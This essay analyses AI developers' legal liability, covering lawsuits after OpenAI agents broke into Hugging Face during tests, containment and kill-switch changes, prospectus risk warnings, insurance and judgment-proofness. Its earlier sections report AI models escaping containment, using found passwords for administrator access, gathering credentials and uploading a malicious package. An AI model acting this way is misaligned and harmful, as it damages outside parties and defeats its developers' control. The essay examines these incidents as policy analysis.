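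Computer misuse laws avoid that difficulty. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Section 502 of California's Penal Code is similar. But legislators wrote these laws with human hackers in mind. The laws generally require the defendant to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI did not tell its models to attack Hugging Face.

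Another California law, in force since 1 January 2026, bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. A claimant must still prove the other elements of the claim, including knowledge. It is unsettled whether a court could treat an agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge. OpenAI published some of its agents' reasoning, including a passage in which one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized".

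A contract claim would depend on what OpenAI had agreed to. If OpenAI had accepted a website's terms of use, the site's owner could argue that the agents broke them on OpenAI's behalf. That would be harder to argue if OpenAI had never signed up to the site. A Hugging Face customer whose data leaked might claim against Hugging Face under its contract with the company, and Hugging Face could then try to recover the money from OpenAI.

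### Who sued, and what the Senate proposed

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its cybersecurity models, and the two companies investigated together. There is no sign that Hugging Face has sued. A supplier of useful technology can sometimes settle a dispute by cooperating instead of paying damages, which lowers its expected liability without making the next intrusion less likely.

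Other parties filed the two known lawsuits over the intrusion. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer misuse and unfair competition laws. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents acted "knowingly" and that employees or executives caused the intrusion with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". It also accuses OpenAI of leaving others to deal with the consequences of its unsafe decisions, citing an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to strengthen their cyber defences.

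LASST is asking for an injunction to stop such practices. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes this would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST has to explain why it can sue over an attack on someone else, so it argues that OpenAI's practices diverted work and resources into responding to the incident.

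California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November, comparing its conduct to a public nuisance, a wrong against the community. He accuses the company of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it. He wants the court to order changes in its practices and impose penalties based on what it earned from the risky parts of its business. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state had singled the company out when other major developers had faced similar problems (Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*).

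On 30 September, the day after LASST sued, several US senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The proposal had not become law by early December.

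Criminal liability would matter most in a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim prefers to cooperate, because a prosecutor can act even if the victim doesn't sue. But most serious crimes require intent or at least recklessness, so Congress would have to decide how careless a developer must be before an unintended attack becomes a crime. The threat of prosecution could also make companies less willing to report such attacks. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about conduct that many of them might never have traced to the company, and under a criminal statute each notice could become evidence against OpenAI or its staff.

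Including users in the proposal would extend the risk to any business that runs agents. VandeHei and Allen expect such businesses to face substantial penalties if their agents do damage, even unintentionally. A senior technology executive at a Wall Street hedge fund told them that the firm would call its top lawyer first if someone breached its systems. Such a victim may be much less forgiving than Hugging Face.

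### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its changes in stages, most of them before anyone had sued over the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Known lawsuits over the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| July | Shut down the research prototype and tightened controls on its research systems | None |
| August | Paused some training and required monitoring of tests with its more capable models | None |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | One, filed on 29 September |
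| November | Announced offline training, a central halt system and staged reviews | Two |

The August measures addressed the failures OpenAI had found in its own response. Automated alerts now go directly to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI also began training its models to stop when a task looks impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Its largest planned training run remained on hold at the end of August.

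The September pause covered internal work and did not affect ChatGPT. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the model had reached the internet. During the pause, it also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for separate reasons.

In November OpenAI announced that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that its strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. This was probably a response to the September incident, in which a kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

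A model must now also pass one review before OpenAI's staff can use it and another before its public release. The first review is the more important change here because it applies to models that OpenAI may never sell.

### Whether expected lawsuits played a part

OpenAI attributes none of these changes to legal exposure. It describes the intrusion as a "warning shot" and explains its response in terms of security and keeping models under human control. That doesn't rule out a legal motive, and neither does the timing. The July and August measures came before the lawsuits, but OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models had broken into another company's systems and that the victim had gone to the police, so it could easily have expected a claim.

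The likely damages, however, are too small to explain the pauses. To use invented figures, suppose Hugging Face spent $3 million on its response and 100 other organisations spent $20,000 each. Repaying all of it would cost OpenAI $5 million. If pausing its most advanced research cost $10 million a day, the 11-day pause in September would have cost $110 million, and would have had to prevent 22 similar sets of claims to pay for itself. The real gap is probably also large, because OpenAI wrote that its response had come "at significant cost".

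A court order is a bigger legal threat than damages. LASST and California want courts to make OpenAI change how it develops its models, and on 28 September Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. A company facing such requests can benefit from showing that it has already fixed the problem. This may have encouraged OpenAI to publish its November measures in detail two days after California sued, though it must have been working on them for longer than that.

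The notices to more than 100 organisations also fit poorly with a strategy of minimising lawsuits, since they created potential claimants. Ruberry (2026) observed in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that the company's legal risks were mounting after the notices. OpenAI's lawyers may still have approved the notices, because a cover-up can lead to punitive damages and some laws require companies to report data breaches. The company was less forthcoming about the German wiki, which unnamed employees said they had known about for weeks.

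There is even less evidence that expected liability influenced OpenAI before the intrusion. OpenAI protected its products much better than its internal tests. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. One would expect this difference if OpenAI had considered claims from its customers but not from strangers harmed during testing. OpenAI's own explanation, that it removed safeguards on purpose to measure the most its models could do, is at least as plausible. Under either explanation, the risk of a lawsuit did not lead OpenAI to make the tests secure enough.

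The clearest legal pressure before July came from statutes in California and the EU. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with them covered some internal uses of models that might get round human oversight. OpenAI had therefore recognised this general kind of risk, but that did not prevent the intrusion.

### Anthropic's response

In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had also reached real systems outside the tests, according to 北京商报. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two affected companies did not know about the unauthorised access until Anthropic told them. Axios reported that the models had not technically escaped, because someone had given them internet access by mistake.

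Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. It later resumed testing under new rules (Kobie, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). OpenAI's experience probably prompted the search, but Anthropic then had its own failures to correct, so its changes were not purely precautionary. There is no evidence that lawsuits drove them, although Anthropic has told investors that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

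Much less is known about changes at other developers. Whether or not they have acted, their legal position has changed, because a company whose model breaks out of a test in 2027 will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The harm at Hugging Face was far smaller than a catastrophe, but isolation, monitoring and a working halt system would help against both. In this area, ordinary legal claims over modest losses could therefore push developers to adopt safeguards that also reduce catastrophic risk.

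## Anthropic's prospectus: lawsuits, insurance and the risk of candour

Anthropic's warning to investors about autonomous AI appeared in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Companies normally discuss the legal claims they expect only with their lawyers, but a prospectus has to describe the main risks to the business, including legal ones. The risks Anthropic lists range from copyright suits to human extinction. The list is good evidence of which claims a developer's lawyers can imagine, but weaker evidence of how the developer makes release decisions.

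### Why a prospectus lists so many risks

American securities law lets investors sue a company whose prospectus misstates or leaves out an important fact, even if the company took reasonable care. A warning costs little by comparison. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, and that shareholders could recover $2 billion if the prospectus hadn't warned them about it. Leaving out the warning has an expected cost of $200,000, while a lawyer might charge $5,000 to write it. The warning would be worth including even if the disaster were ten times less likely.

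Companies therefore list many risks that they do not expect to materialise. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* notes that these warnings also shield a company from future liability. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, does not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, carries a notice that the SEC has not passed judgement on the filing's accuracy.

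*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at about 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. The next longest in the comparison, at 50,400 words, came from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, so length is a poor measure of danger. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

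### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic also disclosed copyright losses that had already occurred. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The filing also lists uncapped indemnities, an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, and the rising cost of insuring Anthropic's directors and officers.

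Anthropic's agents can work for days at a time with deep access to a customer's systems, and might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic warned that its contractual limits on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate" against the resulting claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic's commercial terms limit most claims to a year's fees, so it could owe far more if a court refused to apply the limit.

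Anthropic also said that courts have not settled whether an agent is a product, a service or something else, or when an agent's action legally binds the person who deployed it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave an early indication of the regulator's view in September, when he rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result nobody foresaw.

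Anthropic mentioned malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure as forms of misuse, and said that misuse in biology could do even greater harm (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It acknowledged that people had already used its models in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence, despite its safeguards.

The most unusual warnings concern the models themselves. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. Its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage that work or introduce flaws into later models. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure their alignment.

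Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

### Whether catastrophic risk enters release decisions

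According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic said in its prospectus that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model if its evaluations or monitoring showed that more testing was needed. It warned that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, and that a severe incident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of trust.

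Anthropic's lawyers can therefore imagine a lawsuit over a catastrophe. This weakens one reason to think expected liability might have little effect on catastrophic risk, which is that nobody in the company thinks of such a claim. But thinking of a claim is much easier than estimating its cost. Anthropic had a settlement to refer to for copyright, but its warning about extinction uses the word "could", which fits a one-in-a-million chance as well as the 10% to 25% chance that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has personally estimated of AI destroying humanity.

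The statement about delays is more informative because it matches Anthropic's decision six months earlier to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release. That decision is better evidence than the prospectus that a model's danger can change a release, and Anthropic explained it by the model's abilities, not by lawsuits. In the prospectus, Anthropic listed both the cost of delaying a model and the liability from a severe incident as business risks. It did not need to explain how it weighs the two, so an investor cannot tell whether legal exposure would ever be the deciding reason.

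Anthropic also conceded that its need to build the best models could conflict with its safety practices, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop and test safety measures. An amended prospectus in early November added more text on AI safety, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

### SpaceX's warnings about Grok

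SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went through the same process a few months earlier. In its *S-1/A*, an amended filing from June 2026, SpaceX warned about two modes of its chatbot Grok that have looser limits than the standard product: "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice. It said they increased the risk of explicit content, non-consensual imagery, copyright infringement and harassment, and could lead to lawsuits and enforcement actions.

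Many of these risks had already materialised. Regulators and police in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used SpaceX's AI products to create sexualised images of children and non-consensual explicit images of others. Plaintiffs had filed proposed class actions over the same allegations, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission had opened a large inquiry in February. SpaceX said that it had already lost access to some markets because of regulatory action, and that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores.

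*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company had also reserved $530 million by December for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. A reserve is much stronger evidence of expected liability than a warning, because American accounting rules generally require a reserve when a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, whereas a warning needs only a possibility. Losses from an unprecedented catastrophe could hardly meet the test for a reserve before it happened, so expected liability for it is unlikely to appear in a developer's accounts.

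SpaceX still described the two modes as part of its product in June. It had identified them as a legal risk, along with the likely claims and at least some of the cost, and had kept selling them. Its warnings do not show what restrictions it added in the meantime, but they show that a company can disclose a legal risk in detail and decide that the product is worth the risk.

### Critics of the prospectus

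Mills calls Anthropic's filing unusually candid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it also understated how much it would sacrifice for safety.

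These judgements are compatible, because Mills compares the document with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz compares it with how dangerous he thinks the technology is. Securities law probably encourages what both describe, because it rewards a company for mentioning every risk but doesn't require it to give each one space in proportion to the harm.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a different criticism, that Anthropic described the risks to its shareholders but left out much of the harm its products could do to other people. For example, it mentioned excessive reliance on AI only once and never mentioned the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed, and wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside the prospectus.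 He argues that Anthropic has a reason to do so because it is a public benefit corporation, which must consider the people it affects as well as its shareholders.

The gap Chakravorti describes is the gap between harm and expected liability. If a doctor's diagnostic skills decline after years of using an AI system, patients may suffer, but few could trace an injury to the developer and sue. A company describing risks to its shareholders will naturally write little about such harm, however common it becomes.

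### Insurers' retreat from AI

Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that a catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could pay.

Insurers had begun to limit their exposure about a year earlier. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Insurers usually have to file such wording with state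 regulators, but approval doesn't oblige them to use it, so a business may still find cover elsewhere or pay extra to keep its cover.

These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI, but they also affect developers. A retailer whose insurer will not pay for its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to demand an indemnity from the chatbot's developer. If the developer agrees, it takes on a risk that the insurer declined.

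Insurers are also wary because, as with developers' indemnities, thousands of claims could arrive at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $130 million. Now suppose a single fault in a shared model, with a 1% chance of occurring each year, would trigger all 10,000 claims. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but if the fault occurs, the insurer owes $10 billion. It would need a huge reserve to offer the same cover, so excluding the risk may be cheaper than pricing it.

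Even familiar legal claims can be hard for insurers to price. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reports that before Anthropic settled, it said it felt "inordinate pressure" to avoid a trial that could have cost it as much as $1 trillion. At the maximum damages of $150,000 per work, that figure implies nearly seven million works, far more than the settlement covered. An insurer would have had to set a premium for a single lawsuit that might cost $1.5 billion or several hundred times as much.

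### What the developers could buy

According to Semafor, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering in October 2025 whether to use investors' money to settle lawsuits, because insurers would not fully cover the risk. OpenAI had arranged some cover for new AI risks through Aon, an insurance broker. The Financial Times put this cover at up to $300 million, but one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would have covered only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

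A company that cannot buy enough cover can insure itself, sometimes through a "captive", an insurance company it owns and funds. It pays the captive yearly premiums, and the captive pays its claims. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* points out that one large claim can exhaust an underfunded captive and leave the parent company exposed. OpenAI said at the time that it had no captive but was evaluating different insurance structures.

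Self-insurance works well for losses that a company can afford and that fall on itself. SpaceX, for example, does not usually insure its satellites or rockets, and bears the whole cost when one fails. But when an AI developer self-insures against harm to other people, the victims are not fully paid if its fund and other assets cannot cover the damages.

### What a premium would add

An insurance premium makes a developer pay for the risk of a lawsuit before anyone is hurt. Suppose an insurer charges $3 million a year to cover a model offered to everyone, but $1 million if the developer offers it only to vetted customers. The product team can then compare the $2 million difference with the revenue from wider access. Without an insurer, the company's own staff have to estimate how much wider access adds to the legal risk, and they may be under pressure to launch.

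An insurer also risks its own money, so it has reason to inspect a developer's tests and security and to reward improvements. It can compare several developers, while each developer knows mainly about itself. Losing this outside judgement may matter more than losing the payout, because a rich company can pay for many mistakes but can't easily detect its own overconfidence.

But insurance encourages safety only if the insurer can tell which developers are riskier. With few past claims, it might charge every developer about the same, which would give none of them a reason to improve. Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer pays for part of the harm.

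Ordinary insurance would also charge developers very little for the risk of catastrophe. If a $1 trillion disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, an insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million would expect to lose only $30,000. The premium for that part of the cover might therefore be less than the cost of a single safety test. Compulsory insurance with a much higher limit would raise the premium, if anyone could provide the cover. The lack of ordinary insurance mostly removes the premium developers would pay for the risk of moderate harms, such as a fault that damages many customers' data.

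### Warnings and tests as evidence

Chakravorti reports that Anthropic told investors its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". The fear is realistic because Amodei's public estimates would help a claimant show that a catastrophe was foreseeable. Internal records can do even more damage, because a jury may also award punitive damages if they show that a company knew of a specific danger and ignored it.

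The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a case about the Ford Pinto. The plaintiffs used Ford's own crash tests to show that the company knew the fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

Something similar is happening to AI developers. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, Adam Raine's parents rely partly on test results that the company published, and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion could help claimants in the same way. If OpenAI had been more secretive, its opponents would have less material to quote.

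A lawyer who wants to reduce legal risk might therefore advise against running a test or writing down the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. Testing costs $1 million, and fixing the flaw would delay the launch at a cost of $30 million. If the company doesn't test, a court has a 40% chance of holding it liable for the harm. If it tests, finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, the chance rises to 80% and punitive damages double the amount it owes to $100 million. The second column of figures shows what happens if courts come to regard testing as part of reasonable care and the chance of liability for a flaw in an untested model rises to 90%.

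| Choice | Expected cost if testing is unusual | Expected cost if courts expect testing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Do not test | $2 million | $4.5 million |
| Test, and fix any flaw | $4 million | $4 million |
| Test, and release regardless | $9 million | $9 million |

The company saves money by testing if courts expect it to, but by not testing if testing is unusual, even though the test and the fix together cost less than the $5 million of harm they would be expected to prevent. If the fix cost $2 million, testing would be the cheapest choice in both cases. The incentive not to look for flaws is therefore strongest when fixing them is expensive, as when a dangerous capability could force a company to withhold a whole model.

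But a record of precautions and warnings also helps a defendant, as it helped OpenAI in *Walters*. A company that ran no tests has nothing comparable to show a jury, and a claimant could argue that the failure to test was itself careless.

This reply is strongest for tests that developers already run routinely, since omitting them looks careless. It is weaker for new research into dangers that nobody else has studied, because a company that skips such research is unlikely to fall below the industry's standard. The reply also assumes that the company will fix the problems it finds, since testing leaves a developer worse off if it launches anyway.

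### Meta's lawyers and research on teenagers

The clearest recent dispute over whether lawyers suppress safety research concerns Meta's social media and virtual reality products, not its AI models. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said this followed the 2021 leak of Meta's internal research on teenagers. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

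The following month Yvonne Williams, a judge in the District of Columbia, considered messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers about their findings on teenagers' mental health. Legal advice is normally confidential, but Williams ruled that the messages fell under an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. She found evidence that the lawyers had told researchers to block or limit findings to reduce the company's liability. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had deleted any findings.

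If Williams was right, expected liability changed what Meta's researchers recorded without making teenagers any safer. The tactic can also fail, as it did here when the attempt to limit the evidence was itself used as evidence. There is no comparable public finding about an AI developer's model tests. Legal caution does not seem to have stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from publishing a good deal of unflattering information about their models, but outsiders cannot know which tests they decided not to run.

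### Protecting safety records

Lawmakers have dealt with this problem in other fields by keeping some safety records out of court. A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals report errors to specialised safety organisations without having to give those reports to patients who sue, though the patients can still get their medical records. Federal law also bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages. Federal courts apply a narrower rule to companies in general. If a company improves a product after an injury, the injured person usually cannot use the improvement to prove negligence or a defect, but may be able to use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible.

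A similar law for AI could protect a developer's analysis of what went wrong, or of a danger it found in testing, if the developer shared it with a regulator or other companies. This would reduce the legal risk of looking for problems and let other companies learn from the results. The protection would have to be narrow. If it covered raw test results and chat logs, a developer could send damaging records to a safety body to keep them from a jury, and a family like the Raines might lose the evidence it needs to prove its case. Protecting only the analysis would leave those records available, but developers would still have some reason not to create them.

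## Why a catastrophe may cost the developer little, and proposals to change that

No court can make a developer pay more than it has. A large developer can afford the damages for a false accusation or a copied article, so this limit rarely affects how it treats familiar harms. But the limit could remove most of its financial reason to guard against a catastrophe, and problems of proof could remove much of the rest. Legal scholars have proposed several remedies, and lawmakers have introduced some bills that would increase developers' liability and others that would reduce it.

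### The limit on what a company can lose

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages for a harm it might cause. The standard account comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company decides how much to spend on care by comparing the cost with the damages it expects to avoid.
2. For society, more care is worthwhile as long as another dollar of it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm.
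3. Some accidents would do more harm than the company could pay for.
4. The company can lose only what it owns, so it treats such an accident as if the harm were no larger than its assets.
5. It therefore spends too little on care. It may also take up dangerous activities that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

Someone with $30,000 has the same financial reason to avoid causing $100,000 of harm as to avoid causing $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

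In symbols, if a company spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*) and the harm is *L*, society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. A company with assets *A*, smaller than *L*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* instead. The formula for expected liability therefore needs a cap:

expected liability = (chance of the harm × chance that a court holds the company liable × damages or assets, whichever is smaller) + cost of defence

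Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. A $200 million precaution that halved this chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so society should want the developer to take it. The table shows how much the precaution would save the developer in expected damages, assuming it does not affect the developer's chance of being held liable if the harm occurs.

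| What the developer owns | 30% chance of liability | Certain liability |
|---|---:|---:|
| $50 billion | $7.5 million | $25 million |
| $965 billion | $145 million | $483 million |
| Enough to pay all damages | $150 million | $500 million |

The developer with $50 billion would not buy the precaution even if it were certain to be held liable. A company with Anthropic's 2026 valuation (second row) would save less than the precaution costs at a 30% chance of liability, and unlimited wealth would add only $5 million to the saving. But it would buy the precaution if the chance of liability rose above about 41%. For the largest developers, the difficulty of proving a claim can therefore matter more than the limit on their assets.

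A valuation also overstates what victims could collect. It reflects the future profits investors expect, many of which would disappear after a catastrophe, before any court had ruled. The owners would bear that loss, so they would have a strong reason to prevent the disaster even without the threat of a lawsuit.

### Whether developers are really judgment-proof

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many start-ups could not. Trout thought a liability that size might bankrupt Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, unless investors put in more money. Anthropic's later growth has made that much less likely.

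Trout concludes that the industry has bigger problems than judgment-proofness. Competition pushes companies to spend on capabilities first. OpenAI's research and development cost more than $5 billion in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Work on preventing rare disasters attracts few customers, and its results help rivals as much as the company that paid for it. Founders may also be overconfident, since people who take the risks more seriously are less likely to start such a company. Trout expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

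That is a reasonable conclusion about a $20 billion accident, but a $1 trillion one would exceed what most developers own. Competition and limited assets reinforce each other. A start-up that could run out of money next year has little reason to take precautions against a judgment that might bankrupt it in ten years, especially if they would delay a product its investors are waiting for.

### Proof, delay and short horizons

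To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If a developer skipped a safety test and criminals then used its model to attack a power grid, the victims would have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and led the developer to change the release, even though nobody can observe what would have happened had the test been run.

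Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly flexible towards victims of AI, particularly when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

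The victims would still need evidence that the attackers used that developer's model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what people asked it. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, attackers can run the model privately and leave no such record. Publishing the weights also makes misuse harder to prevent, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw the model. Because victims must prove causation, a developer can therefore face less liability for the more dangerous kind of release.

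A court might also refuse to allow claims on such a scale. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers had no duty to stop workers from catching Covid-19 and infecting their families, partly because of the effect such a duty would have on the wider community. A court could have the same worry about the almost unlimited claims that might follow an epidemic started with a model's help. But a developer whose model helped someone make a virus would have a weaker case than an employer whose workers caught one that was already spreading.

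Delay reduces the threat of liability further. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, losing $50 billion in ten years is equivalent to losing about $19 billion today. The managers who approved the release may also have sold their shares and left before the loss occurs. A company may also expect the government to rescue it if its collapse would damage the economy.

Human extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit and no court to hear it, so a developer's expected liability for that outcome is zero whatever the law provides. However, many precautions against smaller disasters, such as better containment of models, would probably also reduce the risk of extinction.

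### Texas oil producers and bankruptcy

The best evidence that limited assets lead to carelessness comes from other industries. American oil wells can contaminate groundwater, and their owners are often small firms with only a few wells. These firms can go bankrupt and leave others to deal with the damage. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring producers to buy private cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers based each firm's price on its finances and safety record.

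Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study what happened after the requirement took effect in March 2002. Firms had to renew their licences every year in a month the state assigned, so they could not choose a date to avoid the new rule. This makes it easier to separate the rule's effect from other changes in the industry.

Boomhower compared violations of water-protection rules in the two years before and after the law passed. Violations fell noticeably among small producers but hardly changed among large ones. This is what the judgment-proof argument predicts, because large firms already had enough assets to lose. Stricter inspections or a change in the oil price would probably have affected both groups.

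Safer operation explains only part of the fall. Many small producers also cut their output, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Larger firms with better records took over most of the production. Some expensive wells stopped producing, but their oil may have been worth less than the harm they caused.

The Texas law worked partly because insurers understood the risk. Plugging an old well to prevent leaks typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, and insurers could learn from many thousands of wells. They have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

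The law also left most of the clean-up cost uncovered. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that Texas held $565 million in bonds against a projected cost of $37.9 billion. The state can claim the bond money if a producer fails to clean up, but the total would cover about 1.5% of the cost.

Companies can also move a liability to someone who cannot pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas firms were especially likely to sell wells with low revenue, often to firms with lower revenue than their own. After a sale, the wells produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could similarly try to put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's liabilities, a remedy Shavell discusses.

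### Strict liability or negligence

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants developers of advanced AI to face strict liability. He argues that a negligence case usually depends on showing that the defendant failed to take a specific precaution. If nobody knows how to prevent a model from behaving dangerously, there may be no such precaution, and the developer could escape liability even though it chose to release the model. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm anyway, so it would have to consider whether to release the model at all.

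Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a product can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too high. Courts have held drug companies to that standard, and a developer that told a jury it could not control its model would risk punitive damages. In the lawsuits Ramakrishnan examined, developers defended their precautions and did not argue that the harm was impossible to prevent. But the law on this point is less settled than Ramakrishnan suggests. The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* rejected a similar argument. That case concerned a false accusation that nobody believed, however, and a court might be much less tolerant of a model known to help with weapons.

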